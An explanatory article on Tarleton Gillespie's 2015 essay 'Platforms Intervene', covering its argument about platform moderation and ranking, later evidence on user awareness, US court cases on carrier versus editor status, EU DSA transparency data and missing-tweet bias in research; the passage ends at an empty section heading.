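# Tarleton Gillespie's "Platforms Intervene" (2015)

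## What the essay argues and where it came from

*Platforms Intervene* is a two-page essay by the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie about what social media companies do with what their users post. It appeared in spring 2015 in the first issue of the journal *Social Media + Society*, when Gillespie was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research New England and an associate professor at Cornell University. He argues that companies such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube constantly delete posts, suspend users and promote some posts over others, so they partly create the public culture on their sites. The essay has no data or reference list.

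Platforms are online services that host, organise and circulate what their users post. In Gillespie's terms, they intervene when they deliberately delete, suspend, promote or hold back those posts. He counts both content moderation, which means making and enforcing rules about what users may post, and feed algorithms, which choose and order the posts each user sees, as forms of intervention. American law gives companies wide freedom to intervene. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from most liability for their users' posts and also protects them when they remove posts in good faith.

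### The Manifesto issue and Gillespie's earlier work

The journal's editor, Zizi Papacharissi, devoted the first issue to short "Manifesto" pieces by members of the editorial board. There were more than 50, according to *New Piece in Social Media and Society Manifesto Issue*, a notice from the New Political Communication Unit, a British research group with a contributor in the issue. Papacharissi asked the board what social media meant to them, what it should or could be, and what they did not want it to become. She left the form open and invited them to write what they had found no outlet for, which probably explains why Gillespie's piece reads more like a complaint to colleagues than a research article.

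Several contributors questioned the field's vocabulary. Papacharissi's introduction, excerpted in The Living Library's *We Have Always Been Social*, objected to the term "social media", arguing that all media are social. Livingstone (2015), in *From mass to social media*, warned against contrasting the old mass media, supposedly concentrated and one-way, with a new, dispersed and participatory kind. Gillespie's essay fits that warning well, since it mainly compares platforms with newspapers.

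He had worked on the comparison for some years. In *The politics of 'platforms'* (2010), Gillespie examined why companies like YouTube had begun calling themselves platforms. He sorted the dictionary meanings of the word into four groups: a computing system on which others build software, a raised flat surface, a basis for further opportunity, and a political candidate's stage or programme. All four suggest something level and open to anyone. YouTube could therefore use the same word to promise users a chance to speak, promise advertisers and media companies a chance to sell, and tell lawmakers that it was only a host and that liability should fall on users. The word helped to hide the conflicts between these claims.

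It also hid the company's choices. In 2008 YouTube announced that it would algorithmically demote sexually suggestive or profane videos on its "Most Viewed" and similar pages. The videos stayed up but became harder to find, and lists presented as records of what users liked now had limits that users did not know about. YouTube also gave copyright owners a tool, ContentID, that searched for matching audio and video and issued takedown notices automatically. Over two months Warner Music Group used it to send thousands of notices, some to amateurs who had filmed themselves playing along with a record. Gillespie concluded that platforms "are more like traditional media than they care to admit." MediaBerkman's *Tarleton Gillespie on The Politics of Platforms* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave that January, describes the same decisions about what may appear, how to organise it, and what to feature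 or make less visible.

Most of the 2015 argument, including the word "interventions," was already in print in 2010, when Gillespie was criticising how companies described themselves. By 2015 he was criticising how other scholars studied those companies. He developed this later criticism in *Participations*, a published discussion among nine scholars, in which Clark, Couldry and colleagues (2014) respond to his opening statement. There he says it is too easy to acknowledge the role of platforms and then forget about them. As an example, he gives a "covert intervention" by Facebook, a change to its ranking in early 2014 that seemed to favour news sites over viral items from sites like Upworthy.

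The 2014 version is more cautious than the 2015 essay. In it, Gillespie asked whether Facebook had distorted what users wanted or had corrected a distortion that Upworthy caused by engineering its headlines to attract likes. He wondered whether Upworthy's traffic had fallen at all, or had fallen for other reasons. He saw no stable line of cause and effect between Facebook and its users, because each kept adjusting to the other. The two-page 2015 essay includes very little of this mutual adjustment and presents public culture as the result of the company's actions.

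### The argument, step by step

Gillespie treats it as established among scholars that a platform's design, business model and legal setting affect what its users can do and what they end up doing. He says even the best of this work tends to overlook the simpler fact that platforms also "pick and choose" by deleting some of the activity they host, suspending some of the people they connect and using algorithms to push some posts ahead of others.

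Gillespie expects readers to say they already know this. They have heard that Apple once removed some sexy apps, that Twitter suspends trolls, and, about once a year, the technology press reports that Facebook has deleted a photograph that seems to show a breast. He thinks this familiarity gets in the way, because people who have heard a few such stories assume they understand the practice. Most users have little reason to read the rules and never have anything deleted. They may know that the service uses an algorithm somewhere, but they know very little about how it works. He includes himself and other "savvy users" in this.

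Platform companies play down their interventions unless publicity helps them. When critics accused Instagram and Pinterest of hosting images that promoted anorexia, both companies publicized new policies, but there was much less discussion later of whether the policies had worked. Companies are also open about ranking with advertisers, who want to hear that sponsored posts will stay visible longer than ordinary ones. Otherwise, they prefer to stress how much they host and how impartially they treat it.

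Gillespie thinks researchers make the problem worse by the way they write. They say that a post "goes viral" or that a search result comes back, as if no one had arranged it. He wants them to see both as the result of companies selecting and assembling what users supply. He grants that this is gentler than a newspaper editor deciding what to report and what to put on the front page, but he still considers it selection, with many of the same consequences.

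Gillespie argues that suspending a Twitter user is not censorship in the strict sense, because the user can still publish elsewhere on the web, where the rules are looser. But the user loses access to the places where people expect to find such material and where one can build an audience. Gillespie therefore rejects the usual advice to leave if you don't like it, at least for politically or culturally contentious speech.

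Gillespie then says it is reasonable for a platform to have rules and to highlight some posts, but "scale and centrality make a difference," and a platform that becomes massive takes on new obligations. This is the essay's most ambitious claim and its least supported. He does not spell out why size should create duties. The most likely reason is the one he has just given about audiences, that being excluded from the place where nearly everyone is harms a speaker much more than being excluded from a small forum.

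The next part of the essay is for researchers, such as someone who studies political debate by collecting every tweet with a certain hashtag. A careful researcher will already admit that the collection leaves out private tweets and any conversation that did not use the hashtag. But Twitter has also deleted some tweets and suspended some users, and other people may have kept quiet because they expected the same treatment. Twitter displayed some popular tweets in larger type or emailed them to users, and it may have listed the hashtag as trending in some places and for part of the time. All of these actions affect what people wrote and what they replied to.

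Gillespie raises the objection that these disturbances may be too small to matter in a very large collection, and that tweets drop out through sampling and error anyway. He replies only that researchers should still worry, because the platform has shaped the collection according to its algorithms, business model and rules. This does not answer the objection. Unlike random losses, losses that follow a company's policy can bias a result however large the collection is, but that bias can still be negligible. Finding out whether it is requires measurements, which other researchers made later.

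Gillespie ends by asking readers to stop picturing information flowing through a filter and to think of the feed as a manufactured product. Users' posts are the raw material, and the company assembles the feed by choosing some posts, giving prominence to others and throwing some out. He says companies act on their own norms and on ideas about taste, at the request of offended users or worried lawmakers, and always with their economic aims in mind.

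### What users know

Gillespie offers no evidence for what he says about users. On deletion he seems to be right, and one reason is that many people post very little. According to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a summary of survey results from the UK communications regulator, only 49% of adult social media users actively post, share or comment. (The figure for 2024 was 61%, but Ofcom changed its method in between and treats the trend as indicative.)

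An older American poll by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more relevant. Among social media users, 35% of strong conservatives and 20% of strong liberals said that they had had a post reported or removed, and 19% and 12% respectively said that a company had suspended their account. Even though the first pair of figures counts reports as well as removals, a clear majority of both groups had no such experience. But 58% of strong conservatives and 44% of strong liberals had either had content penalised or knew someone who had, so people who have never lost a post may still hear about it from friends, a possibility Gillespie does not consider.

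A study of ranking appeared in the same spring as the essay. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in a study that, according to Social Science Space, ran from April to November 2013. They asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something visible to all her friends, and then asked whether the post would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely, and participants often supposed that a friend had decided to exclude them. The researchers then showed everyone two columns, one with all their friends' posts and one with only those that Facebook had displayed. People who had not known about the filtering were surprised and angry, and the absence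 of posts from close friends and family upset participants most.

The sample was small, with 40 people from around Champaign, Illinois, 21 of whom worked or studied at the local university. The researchers matched it to the US population on gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status but did not draw it at random, so it cannot be used to estimate a national rate. The study still suggests that Gillespie, if anything, overestimated users' awareness when he allowed that they might know the algorithms were there.

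That part has changed. In Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), 85% of UK internet users said they were aware of algorithms that tailor what they see online, up from 81% a year earlier. Awareness was highest among people aged 35 to 44, at about nine in ten, and was 78% among those over 65.

But people can claim to be aware of something without understanding much about it, and the most recent survey is a reason to distrust such claims. In *Confident kids, cautious elders*, Chung (2026) asked 1,205 US adults to rate their understanding of how algorithms select and rank content, then tested their knowledge of filtering, automated decisions, data use and bias. Younger people rated themselves well above older people but scored no better on the test. The more platforms people used daily, the more their confidence exceeded their knowledge. Chung suspects that people mistake familiarity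 for understanding, but notes that a survey taken at one moment cannot prove it. This is close to what Gillespie said in 2015 about things we "know" already. However, Chung's comparison between age groups does not settle how much the average adult understands. The best available evidence on that is Ofcom's 2024 finding that people who use online intermediaries generally have a limited understanding of how these curate the news in their feeds.

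Gillespie had sounded less worried about users in 2013. In *The Increasing Attention towards Platform Politics*, Snurb (2013) reported from a conference of internet researchers that Gillespie had first expected users to be unaware of these issues but no longer thought so. He described increasingly politicised users who had begun to use platforms' rules against the platforms to expose their problems. One of his cases was Apple's removal of some 5,000 apps in 2010, which seems to be the episode he dismisses in the essay as a half-remembered "kerfuffle." The two positions are compatible if the people who fight over the rules are a vocal minority.

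He also hoped that if intervention became a real part of how people thought about platforms, they might approach them differently, expect different things from them, and legislate and study them differently. The limited evidence on individual behaviour is mixed. When Eslami and colleagues wrote to their participants two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as before, but they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it. Chung (2025), in *When knowing more means doing less*, found that young American adults who knew more about algorithms worried more about misinformation but were less likely to correct it or to engage with opposing views, possibly because they felt they had little power over what the algorithm did. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a US poll from September 2026, 46% preferred a chronological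 feed, which shows posts newest first, and 26% an algorithmic one, though the heaviest users preferred the algorithmic feed by 44% to 38%. None of this tests Gillespie's hope that awareness would change how people legislate and study platforms.

### What Gillespie leaves open

Gillespie invites readers to try on the idea that platforms manufacture what we see, "even if it is overstated," rather than presenting it as a finished theory. He does not say which part he thinks is overstated. He gives no estimate of how much platforms delete or how strongly they promote, although his phrase "all the time" implies that the amounts are large. He also does not separate deletion from ranking, even though a deletion affects one post or account and a feed algorithm orders everything its users see.

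Gillespie does not say what the obligations of a massive platform are, only that nobody will work them out until people recognise that platforms select and delete content. He compares platforms to newspaper editors and network broadcasters, whose long-standing duties might suggest an answer, but adds in parentheses that platforms differ from them in important ways. He left those differences for later work, chiefly his 2018 book *Custodians of the Internet*.

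## Three accounts of what a platform is: carrier, editor, custodian

Gillespie compared platforms with newspapers, but American judges and legislators have spent more time comparing them with telephone companies. If a large platform is a common carrier, a business that must serve all comers on equal terms, it should not remove people for their opinions. If it is an editor, the Constitution protects its choices. Gillespie later rejected both descriptions and called platforms custodians. People in all three camps accept his basic point that platforms select what users see, but they disagree about whether the law should restrict that selection, protect it or attach duties to it.

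### Platforms as carriers

Justice Clarence Thomas made the best-known case for the carrier view in April 2021, in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*. The lawsuit was about Donald Trump blocking some Twitter followers while he was president, and the Supreme Court disposed of it as moot after he left office. Thomas agreed, but wrote separately because he thought Twitter's later removal of Trump from the whole service showed a larger problem than Trump's blocking of a few people from his account.

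Thomas argued that platforms resemble older communications networks because they carry information from one user to another. American and English law had long held such businesses to what he called "a general requirement to serve all comers." According to the Federalist Society's *Justice Thomas on Controlling the Tech Giants*, some scholars think this requirement is justified only for carriers with market power, while others would apply it to any carrier that presents itself as open to the public. The first view is close to Gillespie's claim that "scale and centrality" bring obligations.

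Thomas thought this history might allow a legislature to limit platforms' right to exclude, especially if the law did not stop the company from speaking or make it endorse anyone's speech. He wrote that there is "a fair argument" that some platforms are "sufficiently akin to common carriers" for such rules, in a passage quoted in *Deconstructing Justice Thomas' Pro-Censorship Statement in Knight First Amendment v. Trump*, a hostile reply on Eric Goldman's blog. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms* reads him as saying that legislatures could change platforms' status, not that platforms are generally carriers already. The opinion is also not binding, as Brookings' *Justice Thomas sends a message on social media regulation* points out.

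Texas lawmakers acted on the idea later that year, declaring that large platforms function as common carriers and barring any with more than 50 million monthly users from removing, demoting or otherwise disfavouring posts because of their viewpoint. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, sided with the state. It rejected the idea that companies have a "freewheeling First Amendment right to censor what people say" and held that moderation is not speech. The judges reasoned that platforms pass on nearly everything users submit and that nobody mistakes a user's post for the company's opinion. They thought Texas could regulate moderation to protect a diversity of ideas even if it were speech.

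Supreme Court precedents support this side. The Court allowed California to make a shopping mall admit people handing out leaflets, and Congress to make law schools admit military recruiters, because neither host was expressing anything by letting them in.

But even the Texas law, the main attempt to enact the carrier view, left platforms a good deal of room to choose what to carry. The state's solicitor general told the Supreme Court that a platform could still remove every post about Al-Qaeda, as long as it removed hostile posts as well as favourable ones. A telephone company, by contrast, cannot cut off all calls about a subject.

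### Platforms as editors

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged the Texas law and a Florida law from the same year. The Florida law barred platforms from demoting posts by or about political candidates and from acting against news organisations over what they published. The Supreme Court ruled on both cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which is now the main statement of the editor view.

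Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, started from cases about older media. In 1974 the Court had struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from politicians they had criticised. In 1995 it had ruled that the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade in Massachusetts could keep out a gay and lesbian group. Kagan concluded from these cases that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself a form of expression, so a government that orders someone to include what they would rather leave out changes what they are saying.

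This gave Kagan answers to the Fifth Circuit. The parade organisers had let in almost everyone, and the Court had still protected their right to refuse a few. It had also never made that protection depend on the public mistaking the contributors' views for the compiler's. Posts come from users, Kagan wrote, but "the larger offering is the platform's." This is very close to Gillespie's 2015 account of the feed as a product that a company assembles from its users' posts. He took it as a reason to ask what companies owe the public, while Kagan took it as the reason the government must not interfere.

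She did not think the results were necessarily fair. Governments may try to widen access to speech, for example by enforcing competition law, and she left many other kinds of regulation open. But Texas could not correct what its officials saw as a skew against conservatives by forcing companies to carry views they had rejected.

The Court nevertheless neither struck down nor upheld either law. NetChoice had attacked both laws as a whole, so it had to show that their unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with their legitimate ones. The arguments had focused on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and no one had worked out whether the laws also covered direct messages, Gmail's filtering, customer reviews on Etsy or Uber's rides, or whether applying them there would be constitutional. All nine justices agreed to set aside both appeals court decisions and send the cases back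 for that analysis. In the meantime, the trial courts' orders blocking the two laws stayed in place, according to Sieff, Kumar and Gossett (2024), in *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms*.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, called the holding narrow and the rest of Kagan's opinion nonbinding, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court sends major internet case back to the lower courts*. He has a point about the formal holding. But five justices, including Kagan, joined her discussion of editorial rights in full, and she included it expressly to stop the Fifth Circuit from repeating its mistake, so a lower court would be unwise to ignore it.

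The majority's reasoning covers feeds that apply a company's own standards about what is acceptable or trustworthy. In a footnote, Kagan said that the Court was not dealing with algorithms that respond only to how users behave and give them whatever they seem to want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, thought that such algorithms might have weaker protection. She raised a similar doubt about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on it to determine what is hateful, since it is then less clear that any person has made an expressive choice. The editor view is strongest where people at a company write and enforce rules about content, and weaker for ranking that simply predicts what will keep someone scrolling, which is a large part of what Gillespie was complaining about.

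The companies had not always wanted to be editors. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg insisted that Facebook was not a media company. By the time of *Moody*, the trade association representing Facebook told the Supreme Court that Facebook's feed was an edited compilation of speech. These statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can have an editor's constitutional rights without being a media company in the regulatory sense. But the companies had shifted their emphasis from how little they interfere to their right to interfere as they like.

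Meta has since used both kinds of language. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, relax some rules on discussing immigration and gender, and aim its automated systems mainly at illegal and severe violations. It presented this as a return to its roots in free expression and a way to make fewer mistakes. But it did not offer to stop selecting what users see. Notes written by users would replace the fact-checkers' labels, and Meta said it would show more political posts to people whose activity suggested they wanted them. On Kagan's reasoning, deciding to remove less is also an editorial choice, and Meta remains free to reverse it. Someone who holds the carrier view would object that users still depend on the company's goodwill.

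### Platforms as custodians

Gillespie worked out his own position before any of these rulings. In the 2015 essay, he asked researchers to notice moderation. In *Custodians of the Internet*, Gillespie (2018) made it part of the definition of a platform. Besides hosting other people's posts and processing data for advertising and profit, platforms "do, and must, moderate." He argued that moderation is the main thing they sell. Anyone can build a website with no rules, but it would soon fill up with hate and pornography and people would leave. He also pointed out that nearly all users already accept some moderation, since they want platforms to delete spam.

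Gillespie's examples are suggestive, though he claims little for them. In 2003 Friendster kept deleting the profile of Tila Tequila, an early online celebrity, over her revealing photographs. After the fifth deletion she moved to MySpace, where traffic spiked, so its looser rules may have helped the struggling site survive. In 2016 several companies considered buying Twitter but declined, and some financial journalists wondered whether its reputation for harassment was the reason.

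The book also explains how platforms differ from newspapers, which the essay had mentioned only in parentheses. A newspaper controls what it prints largely through its employees' salaries, contracts and professional norms. A platform has no such hold over its users and has to find other methods. People trust it with messages for one another, as they do a telephone company, and it turns those messages into a stream meant to hold an audience's attention, as a broadcaster does. Gillespie concludes that it is a hybrid the law did not anticipate. He is also more careful than in 2015 about how much power this gives companies, and says that public events and users' habits disturb the flow of posts far more than most of the structures platforms impose.

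"Platforms Intervene" never really explains why a hybrid should have public duties. In the book, Gillespie argues that a company this large and this involved in public debate has an "implicit contract" with the public, whatever its terms of service state. He uses fake news as an example. Someone who never saw a false story can still reasonably worry that other voters did, so the harm is to the public and its institutions as well as to individual users. This explains well why people are angry with platforms, but it is a weaker argument that platforms have obligations. Gillespie admits that no court would enforce such a contract and that only public opinion does, and public opinion can demand unreasonable things.

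Gillespie has a better argument from legal history, which he develops most fully in *Platforms Are Not Intermediaries* (2018), a law review article drawn partly from the book. When the United States gave a telephone company a monopoly, it required the company to serve everyone. Broadcasters received licences and had to provide things like news or educational programmes. Section 230 gave internet companies immunity without imposing any obligations in return. Gillespie suggests two ways to correct that.

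One option is to narrow platforms' legal immunity. A service that delivers posts between friends or followers would keep it, including the freedom to moderate in good faith. A service that selects posts to improve the experience and keep people on the site would become more liable for what it assembles. In Gillespie's view, Facebook became the second kind of service when it replaced a chronological list with the News Feed. Search engines would keep the immunity as long as they selected results for their relevance to a query.

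The other is to keep the immunity but attach conditions. He lists twelve possibilities:

- public reporting on how platforms moderate
- minimum standards, which might cover the worst content, response times and appeals
- a way for companies to share good practice without breaching antitrust law
- an ombudsman at each company, or one council to hear complaints about all of them
- money for non-profit groups and digital literacy programmes
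- an expert panel with access to platforms' data
- a government agency that reviews procedures
- labour protections for moderators
- access to moderation data for qualified researchers
- portable records, so that someone who blocks a harasser on one site need not start again on another
- systems that let outsiders audit moderation
- regular reconsideration of Section 230 by legislators

Gillespie says these would govern how companies moderate, not what they remove. That is mostly right, but minimum standards for the worst content would come close to requiring particular removals. The European Union's Digital Services Act now imposes several such duties. In the United States, it is unclear which would survive *Moody*. Texas and Florida had also required platforms to explain individual removals to users. The Eleventh Circuit, which heard the Florida case, thought explaining millions of decisions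 a day was too heavy a burden. The Fifth Circuit thought companies would only have to expand a complaints process they already had. The Supreme Court told both to ask whether the requirement unduly burdens expression. Procedural duties therefore have a better chance of surviving than a rule about which views a platform must carry, but companies would certainly challenge the expensive ones.

Gillespie doubted that such adjustments would be enough, and worried that they might help to preserve the present system. He wanted companies to let users share in the decisions, not only in the work of reporting bad posts. Facebook had tried something similar. From 2009 its users could veto a policy change, but only if 30% of them voted. In a 2012 vote most voters opposed the change, but only 0.038% of users took part, so Facebook went ahead and later dropped the veto. Gillespie calls this a clumsy first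 step that the company should have improved. The low turnout also suggests that few people want to help govern a website.

### Whether editors can keep their immunity

Companies that claim the rights of an editor may also have to accept the liability. The clearest case is *Anderson v. TikTok*. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided it in August 2024, less than two months after *Moody*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the challenge on her For You page. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

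The appeals court revived much of the case. The immunity covers only information that someone else provides. The Supreme Court had just said that a curated feed is the platform's own expression, so the judges reasoned that TikTok's recommendation was TikTok's own speech and not immune. They noted that TikTok might have been immune if the girl had found the video by searching for it. Gillespie had proposed almost the same distinction in 2018. He had also pointed to an earlier decision that denied immunity to Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that asked users about personal characteristics and used the answers to choose which profiles to show them.

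The text of Section 230 provides a strong objection to the ruling. Its definitions include services that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or organise it, so Congress evidently expected some protected companies to select content. Gillespie quotes these words and replies that nobody in 1996 could have anticipated the News Feed. That may be a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it is a less convincing reason for judges to do so. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms*, decided in February 2025, the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result from the Third. The daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The court held that arranging and recommending other people's posts is part of a publisher's work and that Section 230 protects it. After these two decisions, a platform's legal exposure depended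 partly on where someone sued it.

### Whether a removed user can go elsewhere

Whether a platform is a carrier, editor or custodian would matter much less if people could easily leave. On one view, no platform needs to act as a carrier or custodian, because a user it removes can join another or start a website. Justice Thomas disagreed in 2021. He wrote that travellers could always avoid a toll bridge by swimming the river, but that what matters is whether the alternatives are comparable. He thought many platforms had no comparable alternative.

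Gillespie's answer is similar but focuses more on what people lose. In 2015 he stressed access to an audience. In the book he adds that someone who is banned leaves behind a network of contacts, a history of conversations and a personal archive, and may lose work or access to other services. People have more to lose the longer they stay and the larger the platform grows. His own example of Tila Tequila, who brought 40,000 followers with her to MySpace, is evidence against this, but she moved in 2003, when no site was dominant and people were still trying out new ones.

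In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) studied 165 bans affecting 101 influencers. They tracked Google searches for each influencer and visits to the influencer's Wikipedia page, using a quasi-experimental design to separate the effect of a ban from changes that would have happened anyway. They estimated that twelve months after a ban, attention was 63% lower on Google and 43% lower on Wikipedia. Searches and page visits measure public interest, not how many people saw an influencer's posts on other sites. The influencers were also well known, and ordinary users have smaller followings to lose. Even so, attention would probably not fall this much if leaving a platform were easy.

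An earlier study seems to point the other way. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular on the American right, and Parler went offline for more than a month. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used panel data on Americans' computer and phone use and found that Parler's active users moved to sites such as Gab and Rumble. The shutdown raised these users' chance of using other fringe sites on a given day by about 11 percentage points on computers and 16 on phones, and their overall activity on fringe sites did not fall.

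The two results are compatible. Parler's users all lost their site at once, so many of the people they wanted to talk to were also looking for a new place. When a large platform bans one person, the audience stays where it is. The banned person can probably find like-minded people elsewhere, but smaller sites cannot replace access to the general public. This supports Gillespie's reply in the case of politicians, campaigners and others who depend on a wide audience. It does not show whether the right remedy is a duty to carry them, a fair appeal or neither.

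## How much platforms remove, and what that does to research

Gillespie's essay lacked figures on removals, which European law has since made available. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Union enacted in October 2022, requires a platform that restricts someone's content or account to send them a statement of reasons, explaining what it did and why. The platform must also file the statement, without personal details, in a public database that has operated since September 2023. Restrictions include deleting a post, blocking access to it, demoting it, suspending an account and stopping payments. The duty applies whether the platform acts because content is illegal or because it breaks the platform's own terms.

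### Counting the restrictions

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630.27 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Facebook filed 184 million, TikTok and Pinterest 169 million each, and X and LinkedIn only about 0.2 million each. TikTok filed almost one statement for each of its monthly users in the EU.

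The figure for all platforms is much larger. In August 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.7 billion statements from 365 platforms over the previous 180 days, 42% of them for fully automated decisions. The second and third most common violations were unsafe or prohibited products and faulty consumer information, so most of the total probably comes from online marketplaces taking down product listings, which has little to do with public culture.

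Even the social media figure includes actions against accounts and advertisements, so it is not a count of deleted posts. More than three quarters of the statements from Facebook and Instagram concern accounts, and one suspension can remove years of posts or, if the account is new and fake, almost none. Nearly all of YouTube's statements concern advertisements. The database also doesn't record how many posts users published, so researchers can't use it to calculate the share that platforms restricted. Platforms don't have to submit a statement when they recommend a post to millions of people or when their feed algorithms rank one friend's post below another's, so the database leaves out these choices, although Gillespie was at least as concerned about them as about deletion.

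Platforms fill in these records themselves, and the records often differ from the summary reports that the same companies must publish. Trujillo and colleagues compared the numbers in the two sources, which should match, for actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own terms. Such actions make up the great majority of moderation.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
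|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

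The largest gaps are all undercounts, so the database probably understates how often these companies intervene. X files statements only about illegal content, so its 20.9 million other actions are missing. Almost all the statements it does file concern synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, and X says it dealt with practically every case without automation on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible.

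The figures on automation are no more reliable. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated, whereas TikTok marked 91% of its statements as such. The 42% on the Commission's front page therefore depends heavily on how each company interprets the question.

Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, reported 1.58 billion statements from the same eight platforms between March and October 2024, though their figures for the individual platforms add up to only about 1.33 billion. Even the lower total averages 166 million a month, compared with 105 million in late 2025. TikTok and Instagram filed far fewer statements in the later period and Pinterest filed far more, but we can't tell from the totals alone whether the companies changed their moderation or only their reporting.

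Shahi and colleagues found no clear change in how platforms moderated around the European Parliament election of June 2024. They could not explain most of the sudden spikes in the database, because companies chose generic categories and left optional fields blank. The database is therefore much better evidence of how often platforms act than of why. On 10 May 2024, for example, TikTok suspended a large number of accounts and said only that they fell outside the scope of its service and broke its guidelines. LinkedIn was more specific about a group of comments it removed that September, which it labelled as harmful to civic discourse or elections.

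Appeals also provide some evidence about mistakes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaints systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of those they closed. These rates do not apply to moderation as a whole, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

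The Commission also reported that 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, not the law. This supports Gillespie's claim that companies act mainly on their own norms, but the figure somewhat overstates that support because LinkedIn and Pinterest classify content that breaks both the law and their rules as a breach of their rules. Snapchat, the only platform that systematically marks such overlaps, found them in 28.9% of the cases it decided under its terms.

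### What goes missing from a collection of tweets

Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, measured the problem Gillespie warned about in hashtag collections. The measurement covers Twitter before Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X.

Researchers have difficulty finding out which posts have vanished. Elmas used an archive that had saved a random 1% of tweets as people posted them, including those that later disappeared. He drew a control set of about 3.5 million tweets from 2020, taking 10,000 from nearly every day, along with sets on particular topics. In October 2021 he tried to collect the same tweets again through Twitter's API, which lets outside software request data. He could still collect 61% of the control set, 70% of the tweets about the iPhone, and 15% of the tweets about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory whose promoters Twitter had suspended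 in large numbers in January 2021.

Of every 1,000 tweets in the control set, 390 were missing. Account suspensions explained 53% of the losses, or about 207 tweets. The other 183 or so were missing mainly because users had deleted them, closed their accounts or made their accounts private. Twitter's suspensions therefore removed about a fifth of an ordinary sample within two years, and users' own decisions removed nearly as much. Twitter may have caused some of the deletions too, because it sometimes required people to delete a tweet before they could post again. Many of the 207 tweets may have broken no rule, because a suspension hides everything an account has posted.

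The share of losses caused by suspensions depends on the subject. It was only 15% for tweets about the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant and 16% for those about *Game of Thrones*. Across all the sets for which Twitter gave reasons, suspensions caused 54% of the losses, deletions 34% and protected accounts 10%.

The surviving tweets also leaned further left. Elmas estimated users' politics from the accounts they followed, on a scale from −5 for the left to +5 for the right. The average for the control set moved from 0.15 to −0.23. Only 15% of the tweets came from users he could score, so this result describes people with visible political interests, not Twitter as a whole. Right-leaning accounts may have broken the rules more often, or taken part in more of the coordinated campaigns that Twitter was trying to stop. Elmas did not test these explanations, so the shift does not show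 that Twitter punished conservative opinions. Whatever the cause, a researcher who collects the tweets late will have a skewed sample.

How much harm this does depends on the research question. In the QAnon set, the missing tweets mostly promoted the theory, while those still available often contained the words "conspiracy theory". Someone who collected the tweets in late 2021 to learn what believers had said would have found mainly critics. The damage was smaller when Elmas repeated the collection for a published study of how people discuss immigration. Only 45.6% of tweets that portrayed immigrants as a threat were still available, compared with about 65% of those that portrayed them as heroes or victims. Even so, threat was still the most common of these portrayals, and the order of the broader policy themes hardly changed.

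An earlier study by Arkaitz Zubiaga was more reassuring. According to Elmas, Zubiaga revisited 30 collections of tweets about events, found that on average 80% of the tweets were still available, and concluded that the remaining text was still largely representative of the original. Elmas points out that several of the events, such as the Super Bowl, were uncontroversial, and that others dated from years when Twitter may have moderated less. The text can also stay similar overall while tweets from one political side become scarcer. Gillespie's warning therefore applies to contentious topics, especially those that attract organised campaigns, and much less to everyday topics such as a new phone.

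Elmas recommends collecting tweets as people post them, which solves most of this problem. But a live archive still contains nothing from people Twitter had already suspended, or from those who kept quiet because they expected trouble. Gillespie mentioned this second group in the essay, and comparing saved tweets with surviving ones can't show how large it is.

### When the feed changes during an experiment

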